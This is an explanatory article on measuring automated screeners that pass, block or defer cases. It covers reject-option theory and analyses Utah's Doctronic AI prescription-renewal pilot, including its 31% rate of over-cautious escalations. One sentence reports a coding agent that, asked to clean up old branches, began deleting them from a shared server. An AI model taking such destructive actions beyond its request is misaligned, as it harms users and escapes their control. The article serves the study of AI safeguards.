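# Deferral, over-caution and agreement rates as evidence that an automated screener is safe

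## What is a screener that defers, and which numbers does it produce?

A screener is an automated gate that can pass, block or defer each case it receives. It passes a case by letting it go ahead, and it passes or blocks cases without asking a person. When it defers, it hands the case to a person to decide, which many sources call escalation or referral.

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions online and transfers the patient to a doctor when a request needs more attention (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, a classifier checks risky commands before the agent runs them and stops those it rates as dangerous (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

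The idea is much older than either product. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. They say a model may abstain because a case is ambiguous (the available information fits more than one answer) or novel (it looks unlike anything in the training data). They also describe the central trade-off between accuracy on the cases the model decides and coverage (the share of cases it decides). Designers want both to be high, but they can always raise accuracy by letting the model answer only the easy cases, so a high accuracy figure means little without the coverage figure.

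### Blocks and deferrals

A block and a deferral both stop a case from going straight through, and reports often treat them as the same. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for both. The system blocks a case if it cannot identify the patient, match the name on the label or read the prescription details, and it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support. It defers a case to a provider licensed in Utah if a national pharmacy database holds a more recent prescription with a different dose.

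The wording of a refusal doesn't show whether it is a denial or a deferral. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter who tried to refill a normally eligible prescription; the site denied the request and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor. To the patient this looks like a denial, but it counts as a deferral because a person now has the case. Under the draft agreement, Doctronic is to report the number of requests "accepted" and "denied", and the "denied" total could include both denials and deferrals.

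When Anthropic's classifier flags a command, it usually blocks it rather than deferring to a person. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, and the system brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no user to ask, the process ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that the agent sometimes asks the user directly after a block. After repeated blocks, the person gets a stalled session rather than a single command to review, so a deferral rate per session would be very different from one per command.

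The distinction between deferring and blocking matters for the statistics because someone reviews a deferred case, and the operator can record the reviewer's judgment. A blocked case usually gets no second opinion, so a wrong block may leave no trace beyond a complaint or a retry by the agent.

### The table

To judge a screener, you need to know which cases were harmful. A case is harmful if, by some stated standard, it should not have gone ahead as it stood, whether or not it led to injury. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Renewing the prescription for such a patient without a new review is a harmful case even if the patient never bleeds. For coding agents, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel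 versions of the code) and an agent that set about deleting them from the shared server.

The reference standard is whatever determines which cases are harmful, such as an expert panel's verdict or what later happened. The table below has six cells, with the screener's three outcomes as columns and the two kinds of case as rows. Each cell has a letter and an invented count for a stream of 1,000 cases.

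| | Passed | Blocked | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | a = 30 | b = 20 | c = 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | d = 720 | e = 30 | f = 150 | 900 |
| Total | 750 | 50 | 200 | N = 1,000 |

Medicine has the same layout for tests that can come back inconclusive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes the six-cell matrix that Simel and colleagues proposed, which shows positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for people with and without the condition.

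An operator normally knows the bottom row, because the software logs every outcome. The operator can also fill in the deferred column, at least roughly, because a reviewer handles each deferred case and can say whether it needed a person. Filling in the blocked column requires somebody to go back and check the blocked cases.

The difficulty is in the passed column, because the operator knows that 750 cases went through but has no routine way of learning that 30 of them were harmful. A harmful case that the screener passed is a miss, and by the definition of a pass, no person decided it. The operator learns of misses through later harm or a complaint, or by looking for them, for instance by reviewing a random sample of passes (an audit of passes) or by planting cases known to be harmful (seeded cases).

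If the screener had let through 90 harmful cases instead of 30, with the other columns and the total of 750 passes unchanged, the operator's log and every reviewer's verdict on a deferral would have been the same.

A pilot can temporarily let reviewers check the cases a screener would pass. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes a first phase in which a physician reviews every AI-generated renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Because no renewal goes out on the system's decision alone in this phase, the figures describe what the system would have passed. Once renewals go out unreviewed, this check is no longer available.

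### Six rates

All the commonly used rates come from these six cells. For now, we assume in the formulas that reviewers always match the reference standard and call a deferral unnecessary exactly when the case is harmless.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | (c + f) / N | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Over-caution rate | f / (c + f) | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| Agreement rate, passes only | d / (a + d) | 720 / 750 = 96% |
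| Agreement rate, deferrals only | c / (c + f) | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| Agreement rate, all decisions | (b + c + d) / N | 790 / 1,000 = 79% |
| Miss rate | a / (a + b + c) | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| False alarm rate | (e + f) / (d + e + f) | 180 / 900 = 20% |
| Harm rate among passes | a / (a + d) | 30 / 750 = 4% |

Agreement takes up three lines because the rate depends on which decisions are counted. The same screener agrees with its reviewers 96%, 79% or 25% of the time. Under the assumptions above, agreement on deferrals is one minus the over-caution rate, and agreement on passes is one minus the harm rate among passes. Real reviewers overlook things and disagree with one another, so neither equation can be relied on in practice.

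The miss rate and the harm rate among passes both count the harmful cases that got through, but they divide by different totals. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that got through, here 30%, and it measures how well the screener detects harm. The harm rate among passes, here 4%, is the risk that a case that has just passed is harmful. It is low wherever harmful cases are rare, even if the screener is poor. Anthropic uses "false-negative rate" for the share of dangerous actions that its classifier lets through and "false positive rate" for the share of benign actions that it blocks. Medical papers tend to report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

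Deferral, over-caution and agreement rates are the easiest figures to collect, and Utah published them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a deferral rate of 28%, an over-caution rate of 31% and 91% agreement on recommended renewals.

The over-caution rate and the false alarm rate largely count the same errors. Both numerators include the 150 harmless cases that the screener deferred. Dividing these by the 200 deferrals gives an over-caution rate of 75%, which makes the screener sound far too cautious. The same 150 cases are about 17% of the 900 harmless cases, and the 30 harmless cases that the screener blocked bring the false alarm rate up to 20%. If a screener never blocks, the two numerators are identical.

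The over-caution rate is a share of deferred cases, so it can also change when the screener has not. Suppose harmful cases become half as common, falling to 50 in 1,000, while the screener still defers half of the harmful cases and a sixth of the harmless ones. It now defers 25 harmful cases and about 158 harmless ones, so the over-caution rate rises from 75% to 86%, while the false alarm rate stays at 20%.

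The miss rate depends on how deferrals are counted. Here a harmful case counts as a miss only if the screener passed it, so the 50 it deferred are treated as if it had caught them. Some diagnostic studies exclude inconclusive results, which in this example would give 30 misses among 50 harmful cases, or 60%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter rule, "intention to diagnose", under which an indeterminate result in a patient who has the disease counts as a false negative. Under that rule, the miss rate in this example is 80%.

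The strict rule suits scans because an unreadable image leaves the patient without an answer. A deferral at least sends the case to a person. The 30% figure is fair for the screener alone, but it is fair for the screener and the person together only if the person stops all 50.

The distortion is worse when an operator calculates the rates from checked cases alone. Stahlmann and colleagues describe partial verification bias, which arises when people with a positive test are more likely to get the reference standard than people with a negative one. Leaving out the unchecked people makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The bias is most extreme when nobody reviews the cases a screener passes. The 250 blocked and deferred cases include 70 harmful ones, but none of these is a miss because the screener stopped them all, so the calculated miss rate is zero. The calculated false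 alarm rate is 100%, because the screener also stopped every harmless case in the checked set.

### Three claims

Operators and regulators use these figures to support three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the screener behaves like a reviewer, and agreement rates are directly relevant to it. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's draft agreement, cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters in which the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The proposal concludes that the system can match the clinical decision-making of human providers. The Utah Department of Commerce also invited the medical board to evaluate the pilot by "AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

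Another claim is that the screener catches harmful cases. Testing this requires a miss rate, with misses counted against a reference standard that does not simply repeat the screener's own judgement. A high agreement rate is not enough, because reviewers agree with 96% of the invented screener's passes and it still lets through nearly a third of the harmful cases. Regulators of medical tests have kept the two measures separate for years. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has one appendix on calculating sensitivity and specificity and another on calculating agreement.

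The strongest claim is that people come to less harm with the screener than under the alternative. No rate in the table can establish this, because the table doesn't include the alternative. In the example, at least 30 of the 100 harmful cases go ahead. All 100 would have gone ahead with no gate, and 10 would have with a careful reviewer who decided every case and let through a tenth of the harmful ones. Anthropic makes the same comparison for its own classifier, which it calls a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission prompts and arguably a step back for those who carefully check every action. Careful checking may be uncommon, since users accept 93% of the prompts.

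For prescriptions, the comparison also has to include the harm to patients who go without their medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting the prescription. If he is even roughly right, blocking or delaying harmless requests can damage patients' health as well as inconvenience them, and a screener with a low miss rate could still leave patients worse off.

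There is little direct evidence on this so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but a practitioner still had to authorize every request at that stage. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

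## What did Utah report about its AI prescription renewals?

In October 2025 Utah and Doctronic signed a twelve-month agreement that allows the company's AI to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional. The service opened to patients around the turn of the year. In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, and the main figures were deferral, over-caution and agreement rates.

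### What the AI decides

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, the national pharmacy database, and then questions the patient. Under the proposal attached to the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the questions cover what the drug is for, whether it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

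The AI can only renew what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The AI must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one.

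The drug list in the agreement has 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion does not cover every drug for which laboratory tests are relevant. The list includes metformin and statins, though the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

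### Three phases of review

The signed agreement reduces physician review in three steps.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one shows only which renewals the AI would have passed. From phase two onwards, the prescriptions it passes go out before a physician can find a mistake. Fierce Healthcare reports that a 10% sample of renewals is reviewed in phase two, but the agreement provides for review of every one.

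Accounts also differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. Under the current contract, each medication group becomes eligible for phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. The office still has to approve the move. The contract as originally signed counted 250 patients in total, whereas Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

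The change makes phase one a much better test. Under the original rule, phase one could have ended after physicians saw little more than one patient per listed drug. The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if these are the groups, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one. Less common classes, such as eye drugs, could stay in phase one long after blood pressure pills have left it.

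The agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark for phase one, but it doesn't set a rate the company must reach.

### The May results

Doctronic must give the state monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, along with the physicians' agreement rate for each. The contract also requires it to report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but does not require a miss rate. The published results contain much the same kinds of figures.

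The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget reports that in the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the request was unnecessary. Either the first or the second physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state welcomed this level of caution in a new system.

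Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although both draw on the state's data sheet and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

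It is also unclear which escalations the 69% covers. TechTarget applies it to every case the AI escalated, while Fierce Healthcare applies it to "clinical escalations", which might leave out patients who asked for a doctor or requests where the database held a different prescription.

### The figures for 1,000 requests

The counts below apply the published percentages to 1,000 requests, assuming that the 69% covers all escalations and that the AI either recommended or escalated every request, with no blocks.

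| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wanted more information, or judged the escalation appropriate | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Physician accepted the renewal, or judged the escalation unnecessary | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

If a case counts as harmful when the first physician wants more information or agrees that it needed escalating, this table has 258 harmful cases. The AI would have passed 65 of them, a miss rate of 25%. Under a more lenient standard, a recommended renewal counts as a miss only if neither physician accepted it. This leaves about 22 misses among 215 cases, or 10%.

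| | First physician's view | Either physician accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on recommended renewals | 91% | 97% |
| Harm rate among passes | 9% | 3% |
| Misses / harmful cases | 65 / 258 | 22 / 215 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 12% | 11% |

So an agreement rate of 91% is compatible with the AI missing a quarter of the cases in which a physician would have wanted to stop and check. That doesn't mean a quarter of the dangerous renewals got through, because a physician who asks for a recent blood test may get a normal result and renew the prescription the same week. A physician also had to authorize each of the 65 renewals, so no patient received one on the AI's decision alone.

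Both miss rates depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. If only half of the escalations were clinical, and the 69% applied only to those, physicians would have endorsed 97 escalations, called 43 unnecessary, and would not have assessed the other 140. The miss rate by the first physician's view would then be between 22%, if all 140 needed a person, and 40%, if none did.

The calculation also counts every endorsed escalation as a case that should not have passed. But a physician might agree that the AI was right to escalate and then renew the prescription without further checks. If many of the 193 were like this, there would be fewer harmful cases and the miss rate would be higher.

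Doctronic's method partly explains why the 10% figure is the more favourable one. The second physician saw a recommended renewal only if the first had questioned it, so the second review could remove misses from the count but could not add any.

### What the reviewers could see

The biggest assumption is that a renewal was safe whenever a physician accepted it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered.

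That information can have large gaps. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the Surescripts record with a full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. A hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the database. A patient on an antidepressant may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for that drug.

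A physician reading the AI's file can notice a missing laboratory result and ask for it, but is much less likely to notice a missing diagnosis if the patient never mentioned it and the database does not contain it. If the AI recommended renewal in such a case and the physician agreed, the case is among the 655 endorsed renewals. Such cases would make the true miss rate higher than the calculated one, and finding out how much higher would require checking some of the renewals against fuller records.

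The office conceded that the missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which is what the pilot is for. But it advised against requiring access to records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they decline.

The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often rely on little information. Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorization. This is relevant to whether the pilot is worse than what patients get now, but it doesn't help estimate how many harmful cases the AI passes. The May figures also don't include the same measurements for ordinary practice. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other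 co-founder, would need that comparison to support his claim at launch that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor."

### Risk ratings and incidents

Doctronic also used a published framework for medical risk to rate the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported ratings of "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" on its status page. These ratings suggest that few, if any, of the 65 questioned renewals in the calculation were grave errors. They don't cover mistakes that the AI and the physician both made, because Doctronic rated only disagreements.

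The lack of serious incident reports by that point is reassuring about the AI and its physicians working together, but weak evidence about the AI alone. Slow harms, such as a patient staying for months on a drug that no longer suits them, could also take longer than three months to be noticed.

An outside team had also attacked the system to look for weaknesses and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

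### Objections and replies

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

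The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. The last point is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't settle the board's main worry about renewals with no physician involved, which begin in phase two.

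The state changed its plans after the criticism. In the May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide and tightening the rules for several other drugs. For example, before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures, and send the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and regular physician visits. These changes would affect which cases the AI defers, so the rates from the first five months may not hold for the revised system.

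The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in a June letter to the board that the AI's agreement with its reviewers cannot by itself establish that it is safe to use alone. The college wanted independent studies of whether the system misses clinically significant problems and wrongly approves or denies refills. It also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. The calculation above supports the college's main point, since 91% agreement is compatible with a miss rate of 10%, 25% or more.

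The letter went to the board, and the state's closest answer is a general promise on the FAQ page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office says it will verify companies' key figures, giving priority to safety, and let pilots advance only on evidence. Whether this meets the college's objection depends on what the office verifies. An audit could confirm that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and still leave the number of misses unknown.

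Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, had backed the board's call for suspension in May. It feared that physicians under pressure to work quickly would rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations, and it asked regulators to require records of when clinicians intervene or overrule the system. It also complained that evidence for such systems often comes from simulations and the companies' own studies.

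The May results address a little of this. Physicians asked for more information in 9% of recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically. But the agreement rate can't show how closely they read the other 91%, because a reviewer who approves most cases with little scrutiny would also produce a high figure. The state responded to the complaint about evidence by starting an independent review of Doctronic's data.

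Academic critics focused on accountability and on how the system might change. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured a patient. The office's memo partly supports her reading. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that neither term should apply to renewals under the pilot. The office also requires companies to carry insurance that covers AI-related malpractice or to insure themselves.

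Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. Utah's agreement requires written approval for changes to Doctronic's plan. But the plan includes using clinical outcomes to train the AI further, so the system could change within the approved plan after physicians had measured its performance.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI which does a clinician's work should meet common standards for readiness, much as doctors do before they get a licence. Utah has put such a system up for discussion but has not adopted it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, includes a model in which an AI would go through federally evaluated training and a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The slides also list Mello as a member of the state's advisory group.

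Public Citizen cites several legal scholars who think that an AI that prescribes is probably a medical device and therefore subject to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Utah replies that its agreements suspend only state rules and do not affect federal authority. The Associated Press reported in July that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

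### After May

In the slides for the board, the state reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that an independent evaluation had begun. The slides give no rate for agreement between physicians and no findings from the evaluation. In October, KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) described a wider role for third-party evaluators in the state's health pilots but gave no results for Doctronic.

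The Associated Press reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But in October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, still described a physician approving every renewal and gave the results from May. The agreement's first term ended in October. Utah may extend it up to twice, by twelve months each time, but the office must make a new decision for each extension.

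## What does the deferral rate say about safety?

Utah's 28% is the share of requests that the AI handed to a physician, whether or not those requests needed one. Suppose a screener receives 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and defers 28% of all cases. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it never blocks a case and that the reviewer stops every harmful case it defers.

With the same deferral rate and the same number of reviews, a screener can pass very different numbers of the 100 harmful cases. If it picks its 2,800 deferrals at random, it defers about 28 of the harmful cases and passes the other 72. If it defers the 2,800 riskiest cases and these include 90 of the harmful ones, it passes only 10. If it ranks the risks backwards, it could defer 2,800 harmless cases and pass all 100 harmful ones.

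Random deferral is a useful baseline. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which of a small model's answers to send to a larger model, including random deferral at the same rates. A rule trained to choose the deferrals did no detectably better than sending the answers to which the small model gave the lowest probability.

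Utah's published figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. By the earlier calculation, the AI deferred about 75% of the cases that physicians thought needed a closer look. Random deferral at the same rate would have caught about 28%. By the physicians' standard, then, the AI was much better than chance at choosing cases, although they may have been readier to see a problem in a case the AI had already deferred. The 28% deferral rate alone could not support this conclusion, which depends on the physicians' verdicts.

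### Chow's rule

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to answer. The same reasoning applies to a screener.

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the screener can observe. Let L be the loss from passing a harmful case and c the loss from reviewing a case. Passing a harmless case causes no loss.

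- Passing the case has an expected cost of p × L.
- Deferring the case costs c, whether or not it is harmful.

Deferring is cheaper when p × L is greater than c, so the screener should defer when p > c / L.

If a review costs $10 and a passed harmful case costs $1,000, the screener should defer every case with a risk above 1%, even though many of the deferred cases will turn out to be harmless. At these prices, the screener that passes 10 harmful cases costs $28,000 in reviews and $10,000 in harm. The random one also costs $28,000 in reviews, but $72,000 in harm, for the same $100,000 total as reviewing every case or reviewing none.

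Chow's rule sets a cut-off for risk, and the deferral rate is the share of cases above it. That share depends on how much worse an error is than a deferral, the mix of cases, and how much the screener can find out about each one. A rate of 28% could therefore be far too high for one clinic and far too low for another.

Operators often can't express c and L in the same units, because c is a physician's time and L is a patient's injury. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two alternatives that don't require a value for c. An operator can set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides and let it decide as many as possible, or set the share it must decide and minimize the errors. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank cases by risk and defer those above a cut-off. An operator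 with enough physicians to review 28% of cases would therefore defer the riskiest 28%, and the published rate would reflect staffing.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the screener knows p, that the reviewer is perfect and that every review costs the same.

A real screener has to estimate p. If it always reports half the true risk, a cut-off of 1% lets through cases with true risks of up to 2%. The operator can correct this by halving the cut-off, because the cases are still ranked correctly by risk. Errors that change the ranking are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that when a system overestimates some probabilities and underestimates others, there may be no single cut-off that reproduces the ideal deferrals.

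They proposed a separate cut-off for each class and tested it on images of farmland, where the system had to distinguish crops such as potatoes and carrots. Separate cut-offs gave higher accuracy at the rejection rates they tested, up to 20%. But they chose the cut-offs on the same data they used to measure accuracy, so the gain is probably overstated.

The estimates don't have to be exact, because Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a cut-off of 1%, the screener still defers a case if it estimates a 30% risk as 5%, but it wrongly passes one if it estimates a 3% risk as 0.5%. For systems with unreliable probabilities, Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes running the system on cases with known answers and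 choosing the cut-off at which its accepted answers are accurate enough. That cut-off may stop working if later cases differ from the ones used to set it.

If the reviewer stops only 80% of the harmful cases, a deferral prevents less harm, so the cut-off rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Review costs also vary because some cases take much longer than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own review cost and therefore its own cut-off. Queues are harder to account for. When reviewers are busy, each deferral delays the others, so the total delay from deferring one case depends on how many others are waiting. This delay can harm patients if they run out of medicine. The harm from a miss varies too, so a 1% risk might justify a review for a blood thinner but not for an eye drop.

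### Risk and coverage

Since the cut-off is adjustable, researchers usually test a system at many settings and compare its coverage with its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it decides itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) called the relationship between the two the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A graph of selective risk against coverage is a risk-coverage curve. For a screener that never blocks, coverage is the share of cases it passes, and selective risk is the harm rate among those cases if only misses count as errors.

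The table gives an invented curve for the better screener in the example, which passes 10 harmful cases at a deferral rate of 28%.

| Deferral rate | Cases passed | Misses | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Misses with random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 100 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 35 | 0.39% | 0.35% | 90 |
| 28% | 7,200 | 10 | 0.14% | 0.10% | 72 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 50 |
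| 80% | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.03% | 20 |
| 95% | 500 | 3 | 0.60% | 0.03% | 5 |

The first 1,000 deferrals catch 65 harmful cases, the next 1,800 catch 25 and the 2,200 after that catch only 6. If the screener deferred cases at random, the selective risk would stay at about 1% however many it deferred. A published deferral rate is therefore not enough to work out the selective risk.

Selective risk can be misleading when an operator compares settings. This screener rates three of the harmful cases as very safe, so it passes them even when it defers 95% of cases. Only 500 cases pass at that setting, so the selective risk is 3 in 500, or 0.60%, which is more than four times as high as at a deferral rate of 28%. But only 3 harmful cases get through, compared with 10 at the 28% rate.

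In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed generalized risk, which is the number of silent failures (errors the system makes without deferring) divided by the number of all cases. Generalized risk can't rise when the screener defers more cases, because the total stays the same and the number of silent failures can only fall or stay level. Selective risk, which divides silent failures by only the cases the system decides, is still the right figure for a patient whose renewal the screener has just passed.

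The choice of measure also affects which systems look best. Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that this area is a weighted average of the errors. The weight of an error is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases in which the system is no more confident than it is in the case it got wrong. An error at the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and an error at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. Under generalized risk, the weight is proportional to G, so the second error counts only about twice as much as the first.

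Traub and colleagues found that this made a difference in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors scored better on the usual area. The better method scored worse because of a few very confident failures on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. Switching to the area under the generalized risk curve changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

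Generalized risk is zero for a screener that defers everything, so it needs to be reported with the deferral rate. Selective and generalized risk curves also usually count every error equally. Renewing a blood thinner for a patient with an ulcer would count the same as renewing a statin that a patient no longer needs. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one makes more harmful errors.

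### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A risk-coverage curve describes how the screener performs on the kinds of cases in the test, and it may later receive different kinds. This matters because ambiguity and novelty, the two reasons for deferral described earlier, must be detected differently.

For example, a case is ambiguous if a patient taking a blood pressure drug reports dizziness, which may or may not be a side effect. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data won't help if the information needed to tell the possibilities apart is missing. A physician can help by asking more questions or taking a blood pressure reading.

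A case is novel if, for example, the patient takes a combination of drugs that never appeared in the training data. Cases can also be novel because a sensor is faulty, because someone designed the input to fool the system, or because the cases that arrive have changed over time (drift).

Many common classifiers can detect ambiguous cases but not unfamiliar ones. They learn a boundary between classes, such as harmful and harmless, and are least confident near it, but they don't learn what a typical case looks like. An unfamiliar case can lie far from the boundary on the harmless side, and the classifier will be very confident about it even though its training data contained nothing similar.

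Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and rejects those with few close matches. This filter can't catch ambiguous cases of a familiar kind, so a screener may also need a check for ambiguity. Utah's fixed drug list is a crude filter for novelty because it excludes unlisted drugs but not unusual patients who take listed ones.

A confident error in an unfamiliar case doesn't raise the deferral rate, because the screener passes the case instead of deferring it. Suppose 200 cases of a new kind are added to the 10,000 in the example. Forty of them are harmful, and the screener confidently passes all 200. Misses rise from 10 to 50, while the deferral rate falls from 28% to 27.5%. An operator who watched only the rate would probably attribute such a small drop to chance.

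Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of an AI agent that can hand its work to another agent. In the model, the avoidable loss depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own chance of success. Shaikh identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main obstacle. Testing can reveal such errors only if it includes unfamiliar cases.

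### Language models' confidence

Operators of a screener built on a language model can have the model report its confidence in each answer and defer the cases where confidence is low. For this to work, the model has to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. It also helps if the model is calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to separate wrong answers from right ones, because the operator can move the cut-off for deferral.

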